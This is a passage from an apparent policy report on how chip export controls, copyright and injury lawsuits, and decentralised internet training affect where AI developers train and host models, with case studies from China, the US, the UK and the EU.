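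The largest developers did the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, mostly under leases from foreign owners. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, where it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies' access to chips abroad can involve several other companies. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 chips from Nvidia to the server maker Aivres, which sold them to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. In Malaysia, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL group data centre in Johor, according to New York Times reporting that The Business Times repeated.

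Reporters could name the owner, the operator and the customer in both cases, although an intermediary such as Speedmatrix can make it harder to see who is using the chips. All three have something to lose. YTL and Indosat are large companies with buildings they cannot move, and they need further supplies from Nvidia. Malaysia's government also decided in November 2026 to alert its data centres about companies on American blacklists.

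Chinese developers had few other places to get computing power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, China had about 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. A developer that wants thousands of fast chips outside the United States and China can therefore get them from only a fairly small number of businesses.

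None of the documented cases involves a leading Chinese developer training its main model on volunteers' computers. The technology was immature for much of the period, since start-ups began serious attempts only around 2024, but it was available by 2025, when Chinese companies were moving more work to South-East Asia. The decentralised runs that Kryś and colleagues describe had reached about ten billion parameters by then, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek V3. Kryś and colleagues also point out that the new methods reduce how often chips must communicate, sometimes by a factor of 500, but not how many chips a developer needs. Renting from a single provider gives a developer both the chips and fast connections between them.

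Gomes argues that restrictions drive AI work out of places where somebody can audit it and towards informal networks, offshore providers and smugglers. The Chinese record supports the claim that work moves, but gives less support to the claim that oversight suffers, because offshore renting and smuggling have different effects. By pushing some Chinese work offshore, the controls brought it closer to the reach of American law. The American government can stop a training run in Johor more easily than the same run in Beijing, because the data centre's owner depends on American chips.

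A plaintiff might be able to name the company that rented out the computers, but this would not necessarily help them. Under ordinary principles, that company has contributed little to an injury that a model causes months later. It matters more as a gatekeeper for governments than as a source of compensation.

### Whether the controls made Chinese developers publish weights

A developer with few chips can publish a model's weights and let other companies run it. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for access to its models because it was short of servers. Microsoft and Amazon had already begun offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their own servers. If chip controls caused DeepSeek's shortage, they also made open weights more useful to it.

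But this benefit need not have been the reason for publishing weights, which DeepSeek had been doing for more than a year by then. In the July 2024 interview, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's real problem, more than money. He linked openness to talent and respect, and did not cite the chip controls as a reason for it. The reasons a Moonshot engineer gave a year later, recognition and outside help with software, did not depend on a chip shortage either.

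China's move toward open-source AI also began before the controls. Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.AI gave researchers access to the weights of GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first rule. The Chinese government had endorsed open-source software in its five-year plan of March 2021, and encouraged open-source AI in a national plan of August 2025. American policy may still have played a part, because the sanctions on Huawei in 2019 had shown Chinese officials the danger of relying on foreign technology. If so, the cause was a wider trade conflict rather than the later shortage of AI chips.

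The controls applied to every large Chinese developer, but they made different choices about publishing their models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, defended closed models in 2024. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would publish its next main model, and it did so that June. The announcement came just after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and Baidu's access to chips had not suddenly changed. ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed throughout 2025, and Alibaba has withheld its strongest models.

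A chip shortage could explain these differences if it pushed only the smaller companies towards open weights. Alibaba and ByteDance can afford many more chips than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI, so they can host their own models and charge for them. However, the smaller companies also started with fewer customers and less well-known names, which are good reasons to give a model away even when chips are plentiful. Mistral, based in Paris, released the weights of its first model without facing any embargo.

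Foreign demand is probably the strongest link between chip controls and Chinese developers' decisions to publish their models. Gomes notes that many governments and companies outside the United States and China lack the hardware to train a model but can adapt a small one published by someone else. Chinese developers can win those users by publishing models, without using scarce chips to host them, so the controls make publication more attractive. But developers would have much the same reason to publish if the controls ended, because foreign users distrust Chinese servers.

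Chip export controls therefore probably strengthened smaller Chinese developers' existing preference for open weights. Liability for harm would not have the same effect, because it does not leave developers short of servers.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restrict the renting of computing power until 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

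The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. If the engineers who flew to Malaysia rented H100s, their chips would have totalled about three times the threshold.

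Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers data centres that buy chips and later take on a large Chinese customer. Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-owned company that qualifies for an exclusion. BIS also formally deleted the control on model weights that it had abandoned in 2025.

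BIS is using suppliers and data centres as gatekeepers by placing these duties on them. The duties apply only if a supplier knows about the use, which could tempt suppliers not to ask. But American export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, much as Posner did in the Aimster case.

A threshold can also encourage developers to split one training run into smaller jobs and give each to a different cloud company, so that no company sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a run of that size could be split across three data centres, each just below the limit. A run on 50,000 H100s would need at least 66 data centres.

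BIS tried to prevent this by adding together the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a single unit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them as one, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The rule is harder to enforce when the sites belong to unrelated companies. Someone monitoring network traffic might notice regular exchanges between the sites, but the computers that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and developers can make the intervals longer. Kryś and colleagues think detection would be difficult unless cloud providers share information.

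If Chinese developers split their training runs across sites, the chip rules will have made training more dispersed. It would still be distributed training in the strict sense, because one company would coordinate the work and every site would have a known landlord. A court or government could find it harder to discover the run, but could identify the developer just as easily once it published the model under its own name.

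### Moonshot's expected delay and the bills before Congress

The rule's early effects suggest that overseas computing had become important. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release needed a fixed amount of computation and nothing else caused delay, a doubled interval would imply that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. This is a rough guess, and the reported interval comes from unnamed people who may want to make the rule look effective or harmful.

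Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. The new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, but one source said that American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed it. The rule has also affected data centres in Asia, which began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19.

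If the rule slows Moonshot and Z.AI as much as the sources expect, the strongest open-weight models will be released less often, and the gap between open and closed models may widen. Export controls pushed small developers towards openness by making chips scarce, but they could also leave those developers with less to publish.

Congress may put some of these limits into law. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had added a chip bill to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of such measures.

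*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, restrict remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

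Nvidia has already moved in the same direction, announcing on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips for government audits. This would make it easier to find which data centre holds a chip, though not necessarily which customer is using it. If the bills pass, BIS will also find it harder to abandon the limits on remote use the way it abandoned the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply.

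## Copyright and injury lawsuits and the location of AI work, 2023 to 2026

Copyright has cost AI developers more than any other kind of lawsuit. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls this the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit. Copyright is also territorial, so copying that happens in Japan comes under Japanese law even if an American company does it. If liability drives developers to move their work, copyright liability is therefore one of the kinds most likely to do so.

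### What Anthropic paid for

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without a licence. He ruled the same for Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, but not for the millions of pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library. The settlement therefore compensates for the pirated copies, not for the training.

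The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approves a settlement in which Anthropic pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. If the authors had won at trial, damages would ordinarily have ranged from $750 to $150,000 a work, or from $362 million to $72 billion in total. The authors gave up their claims over past copying, but they can still sue over the output of Anthropic's models and over anything the company has done since 25 August 2025. Writer Beware reports that in August 2026 two groups of lawyers appealed over their fees and one author appealed partly over the size of the payments.

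Anthropic had begun to change how it acquired books before the authors sued it in August 2024. Alsup's ruling quotes internal evidence that the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, then bought and scanned millions of printed books. This is unusually direct evidence of a developer responding to the prospect of liability, in this case by buying books.

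Buying seven million books at an assumed $20 a copy would also have cost only $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Moving the work abroad would have been a poor substitute for buying them, even in countries with permissive copyright rules, because several of those rules do not clearly protect a developer who knowingly uses pirate sites.

### The unsettled American cases

That calculation depends on training remaining lawful. American courts had not settled whether training is lawful by 5 November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 copyright suits against AI companies in August.

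Judge Vince Chhabria, who also heard the Lido case, ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but on the ground that the authors had presented too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, Chhabria's position is that training AI on copyrighted books is usually not fair use. Meta still faces a trial on other issues. Copyhype (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chhabria refused to let the authors appeal early over Meta's downloading of pirated books.

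The only appeals court to have ruled on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a competing search tool. The Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory on 29 September 2026, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group of copyright owners, expects the reasoning to spread. The judges said that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross, a small company with few assets, had closed in early 2021 rather than move to another country, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

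The New York Times' suit against OpenAI may matter most. OpenAI relies on the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta. The Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases never showed that a chatbot's answers competed with their work, whereas ChatGPT's answers can replace its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The two sides had until 6 November 2026 to file their final written arguments on whether the judge should decide the case without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). If the Times wins, developers will need licences, which cost far more than single copies, and training in a more permissive country will become more attractive.

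Developers can also avoid liability by making a deal with the copyright owners. Universal Music settled with Udio, a song-generating service, in October 2025. Udio then stopped letting users download their songs and announced a licensed service that would keep songs on its platform. Here liability produced tighter central control, much as licensed streaming did after Napster.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

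Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that Stability had used millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims*, by Stability's law firm, Bird & Bird, gives the most detailed account of how the case narrowed.

British copyright applies to copying in the United Kingdom, and Stability said all the training had taken place elsewhere. Getty asked the court to infer that some had taken place in Britain, because Stability was a British company with developers there. In 2023 that was enough for the court to let the claim proceed. Seven weeks before the trial, Getty produced 28 pages of detail on the training, and the judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Stability that this was very late and that allowing all of it would be unfair. Getty dropped the claim in June 2025,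 after both sides had presented their evidence. According to Tobitt (2025), it admitted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* explains that Smith later put wording into her order to make clear that she had not decided whether training infringes copyright.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train abroad and stay out of reach of British copyright. That gives them a reason to train abroad, but it probably does not explain where Stability trained. According to its published description, the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on Amazon's servers in the eastern United States, months before Getty sued. Amazon had the chips there. A company worried mainly about copyright would be unlikely to have chosen a country where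 wilful infringement can cost $150,000 a work. Getty also sued in the United States, and refiled that case in California in August 2025.

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself. Stability had let people in Britain download the weights, and British law prohibits importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file of weights. But she held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the protected work, and Getty had conceded that the weights contained none of its pictures. On her reading, a model trained on a work is not an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy of that work.

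Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted by Tobitt). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer that trains abroad will face more risk if it publishes its weights in Britain than if it hosts the model overseas, because a hosted model's weights need never enter the country.

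In a smaller finding, Smith held that Stability was not directly liable for any wrongs arising from the release of the first version of Stable Diffusion, which researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich had published on their own web pages. Dividing the work among organisations therefore reduced Stability's liability, but the company had worked with the researchers before any lawsuit, and nothing suggests it did so for legal protection.

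### Munich, Tokyo and Brussels

A week after Smith's judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs almost word for word in answer to simple requests. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that the stored lyrics counted as copies, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover them. It held OpenAI, not the users who had asked for the lyrics, responsible for the answers. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling.

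The two courts disagreed about the law less than the outcomes suggest, because Getty had conceded the point that GEMA proved. The Munich ruling gives developers much less reason to move training, since German users receive the answers in Germany wherever the developer trained the model. It also makes open weights riskier, because anyone who publishes a model containing lyrics is distributing copies of them. A developer can reduce both risks by training its models not to recite songs and by filtering their answers, but filtering works reliably only on a hosted model. In November 2026, an adviser to the European Union's highest court similarly suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

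Some countries have deliberately made training easier. Since 2019 Japan has let companies copy protected works for purposes such as data analysis, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the works and the copying does not unreasonably harm their owners. In 2021 Singapore passed an exception for computational data analysis that covers commercial use and cannot be overridden by contract. But Singapore's exception requires lawful access to the work, and Japanese government guidance warns developers against knowingly collecting material from pirate sites, so Anthropic's pirate library would have been legally risky in either country.

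No major developer is publicly known to have moved its training because of copyright. OpenAI opened offices in Tokyo and Singapore in 2024, but sales and support offices are not evidence of where a company trains its models. Japan's copyright exception was already in force when today's large developers built their main clusters, mostly in the United States, where they had chips, electricity and staff. Developers rarely disclose where each training run takes place, so a few moves could have gone unnoticed. A large shift would be harder to hide, because large clusters need power stations and planning permission.

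Companies have been more willing to warn of such a shift. OpenAI, which was lobbying for a favourable rule, told the American government in March 2025 that the race for AI would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use copyrighted data freely and American ones could not.

The European Union has tried to make the place of training irrelevant. Its AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, including for honouring copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. According to the preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. Open-weight developers must also comply, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

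This approach relies on access to the market instead of territorial copyright, much as the American oil act relied on shipowners' need to enter American ports. It probably does not go as far as the preamble suggests, because a preamble does not create binding duties and an author cannot easily sue in Paris over copying that was lawful in Tokyo. The duty to have a policy is also narrower than a duty to pay damages. But if regulators enforce the duty, a developer will gain little by moving its training unless it also gives up European customers.

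### Injury suits against chatbot makers

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue.

Character Technologies responded by announcing new safety features on the day Garcia sued, introducing a separate model for teenagers that December, and adding reports for parents the following spring. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

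OpenAI followed a similar course after the parents of Adam Raine sued it in August 2025. Within days it promised parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. It also announced a system for estimating users' ages so that it could treat teenagers differently. It still denied responsibility in court and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits at least sped up these changes, but the companies also faced other pressures in the same months. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies and several others about how their chatbots affect children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. When Character Technologies announced its ban on open-ended chat, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators.

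Neither company is known to have moved its business, training or servers abroad in response, and the changes they made required more central control. Only the provider of a hosted service can estimate a user's age, alert a parent or exclude teenagers. Moving would have helped the companies little, because the families live in America and a court can often hear a claim against a foreign company that serves customers in its state. To avoid liability, a chatbot company would also have to put its assets abroad, and it would still depend on American app stores and payment firms.

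There is better evidence of risky work moving between companies. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it. They left in 2021 to found Character Technologies, and Shazeer later said that large companies saw "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun. This resembles the theory that large firms leave hazardous work to small ones, except that Google did not hand the work over and Shazeer was talking about reputation, not damages. Their departure also gave Google limited protection from lawsuits. Google hired the two founders back in 2024 and paid to license the start-up's technology, and the judge in Florida let Garcia pursue claims against both companies.

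Stricter rules at well-known companies may also lead some teenagers to use smaller apps or run models on their own computers. A study of what the defendants did would not include these users.

### Nudification services

Nudification services use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people, usually women or girls, into fake nudes. Many appear to run models derived from open image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which need only modest hardware. In July 2025, Wired reported on a study of 85 nudification websites by the publication Indicator. Together, the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year.

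Lawsuits have worked best against operators whom plaintiffs could find. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular sites in August 2024. By June 2025, according to the city, ten had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. Sites that only blocked Californians could still serve users elsewhere. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check visitors' ages, though the company had already blocked British users.

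ClothOff, one of the best-known services, has been much harder for courts to reach. A New Jersey teenager sued it in October 2025 with help from a clinic at Yale Law School, after a classmate allegedly used it on her photographs. The defendant company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe its operators are in Belarus. Kazaa's owner was also registered offshore, but its managers worked where a court could reach them.

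Companies that provide hosting, sign-in or payment services can act against a site without finding its operator. Of the 85 sites, 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let people sign in with a Google account. Operators have hidden payments by passing them through websites that seem to sell something else, so payment firms have more power over businesses that operate openly. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share image models, lost its card processor and stopped hosting models designed to imitate real people, though anyone who had already downloaded those models could still use them.

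Nudification services come closest to what the theory predicts, since their operators hide, register companies offshore and rely on models that no developer can recall. But liability for damages is probably not the main reason. Making nude images of real people without their consent is a crime in a growing number of places, so anonymous operators also risk prosecution. More importantly, these services cannot respond to liability by taking more care, as Character Technologies could by excluding children, because undressing people is what they sell. Liability is most likely to drive operators into hiding when they cannot remove the harm without giving up the product.

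The same abuse has had a different outcome at a large developer. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, several regulators opened investigations, and by mid-January the company had restricted the feature. It acted late and under pressure, but governments had an identifiable company they could press to act.

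An EU ban on AI nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban is too new to have shown any effect. It gives regulators firm grounds to act against companies that openly offer such tools, but collecting a fine from an anonymous operator in Belarus will be no easier than collecting damages.

### Moving, and leaving a market

An injured person's options depend on which kind of offshoring a developer chooses, and they differ again if it simply stops serving a country.

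| Change | Example | What a claimant could still do | Main apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 | Sue where it has customers or assets | American limits on investment and chips |
| Moving the training | Chinese developers rented data centres in South-East Asia | Sue over the model's answers, or over published weights | Chip export controls |
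| Moving the servers | Heretic set up a mirror site in Germany | Pursue the new host, or the project's members | A legal notice from Meta |
| Leaving a market | Meta withheld multimodal Llama models from the EU | Sue over any harm that still reaches the country | European regulation, mainly of personal data |

Only Heretic moved because of a legal claim, and it moved copies of models that already existed.

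Meta is the clearest case of a large developer keeping a model out of a market for legal reasons. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A month earlier, the Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The dispute was about permission to use personal data, not compensation for injuries, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive did not yet apply.

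Meta released Llama 3.2 that September under a licence that gave no rights in the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use the text-only models released at the same time, and products that others had built with the multimodal ones. Because the weights were public elsewhere, the restriction depended on Europeans obeying the licence. It probably deterred companies with legal departments, such as banks and car makers, far more than it deterred hobbyists. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month it announced that it would start training on Europeans' public posts.

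A hosted service can leave a country more completely, and can also return. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

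## Training AI models over the internet, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT from Italy and later restore it because one company ran the service. If many owners trained a model together over the internet, there might be no single company for a regulator or plaintiff to pursue. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2020 method for this kind of training and a run reported in 2021. In that run, volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days what would have taken a standard eight-chip machine more than three months. Start-ups have since trained models with tens of billions of parameters this way.

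### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. In the simplest arrangement, every computer holds a copy of the model and uses a different part of the same batch of text to calculate how each parameter should change. The computers then average their results and update their copies before any of them starts the next batch, so at every step they exchange about as many numbers as the model has parameters.

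Data-centre links carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits, about a thousandth as much, according to *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026), and home uploads are slower still.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long computers would take to exchange updates over the internet while training a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, each computer has to send and receive about 21 trillion bits per update. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, that takes about eight days. DeepSeek's training involved roughly 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes at that speed, the largest possible model would have about 600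 million parameters.

### How developers reduce the traffic

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which computers communicate much less often. It works as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps.
3. It calculates how far each parameter has moved since the start and sends only that total change.
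4. The sites average the changes and apply the result to the shared model.
5. Every site begins again from the updated model.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites train separately and end with values of 1.06 and 1.02. The average change is 0.04, so in the simplest version both sites start the next round at 1.04. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold, and Douillard's team found only a small loss of quality. That reduction would shorten the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten.

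Compression can reduce the traffic much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the start-up Covenant AI divided most of each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. This shrank each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each computer also recorded what it had left out and added this to later updates, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

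In Epoch AI's example, this compression would cut the time spent sending updates from ten years to less than a month. A developer who compressed updates this much and also exchanged them only every 500 steps might lose too much quality, and Covenant AI exchanged them every 30 steps. Even so, its computers spent only about 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of training. The earlier INTELLECT-1 run, for a model one-seventh the size, needed 8.3 minutes of communication after every 38 minutes of training.

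DiLoCo still requires each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers once the model is large. The start-up Pluralis Research instead splits the model, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Over a 100 Mbps connection, one transfer between machines would take about five seconds, and a single pass through all 32 layers about three minutes. Training takes hundreds of thousands of passes. Pluralis restricts the intermediate results to a form that it can compress about 100-fold, which cuts each transfer to a twentieth of a second.

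Splitting a model across machines becomes easier as the model grows. Doubling its width doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the computation each one does, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues at Pluralis therefore expect slow connections to matter less for large models than for the small ones they have trained.

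Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its main training, suits slow connections better. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scattered machines can produce the attempts with a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest one. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from a model that Alibaba had already trained. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the original model, though they are unsure whether scattered training was the cause.

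### What dispersal costs

These methods reduce communication but need more computation to reach the same quality. Epoch AI cites experiments in which increasing the number of DiLoCo sites from one to eight reduced quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a conventional one. Newer methods may reduce this loss of quality. In *SPICE* (2026), each computer sends fewer numbers to more of its neighbours, which limits the loss as the number of copies of the model grows.

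Participants also come and go. Pluralis's latest run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Relative to the computing power available, the run processed text at 63% of the rate of a conventional cluster. The model was nearly as good as one Pluralis trained centrally for comparison, so the main drawback was slower training.

BitTorrent lost almost no performance by decentralising, but AI training loses much more because a developer needs more chips to get the same result. A company that only wanted to reduce its liability could do so at lower cost by training in a data centre and publishing the weights.

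### The runs so far

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for every token of text. The table applies this estimate to Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B.

| Run | Organiser | Size | Computation (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100 chips |
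| Protocol Model 8B (2025) | Pluralis | 8 billion parameters | At least 6 × 10^22 | None from outside; a separate 7.5-billion-parameter run used over 1,700 consumer chips |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Prime Intellect | 32 billion parameters | Not comparable; reinforcement learning only | More than 800 machines |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
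| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in total, at most 20 per round |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |

Covenant-72B was the largest of these and the first to produce a respectable large model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse on several other tests. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing, though its training had not finished.

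Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so matching it in 2026 is a modest achievement by the standards of conventional training. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Covenant-72B's participants were not typical volunteers either, since each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A full round of 20 participants therefore used at least 160. Anyone who owns or rents such equipment has a supplier and probably a business. Pluralis came closer to pooling home computers, but its 2026 run used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation.

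Marin, another open project, began at Stanford University and started training a 535-billion-parameter model on a conventional cluster in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) attributes the computing power to a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run would use 11 Nvidia racks for about three months and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than five times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. Marin shows that a project can be very open, publishing its code, data and training records as it goes, and still have a known organiser.

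Scattered computers may be more useful for adapting existing models than for training new ones. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* focuses on further training of open-weight models, and its method matched or exceeded ordinary uncompressed training in the tests. A group using it would still depend on whoever paid to train the original model.

### When internet training might catch up

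In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional ones, such as the run for xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year and close in about five years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000-fold and would put the crossover in 2031.

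This result is sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI also reports that internet runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020. Over five years, that is about 14-fold a year, and at that rate closing a 1,000-fold gap would take six and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last, mainly because organisers would have to recruit an enormous amount of hardware. Plenty exists, since the largest data centre holds less than 2% of all AI chips and many of the rest are idle at times, but people have rarely pooled computers on the necessary scale. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, simulated proteins and at its peak performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training network of that speed could deliver about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 required. Kryś and colleagues caution that this comparison is rough because protein simulation and AI training use computers very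 differently.

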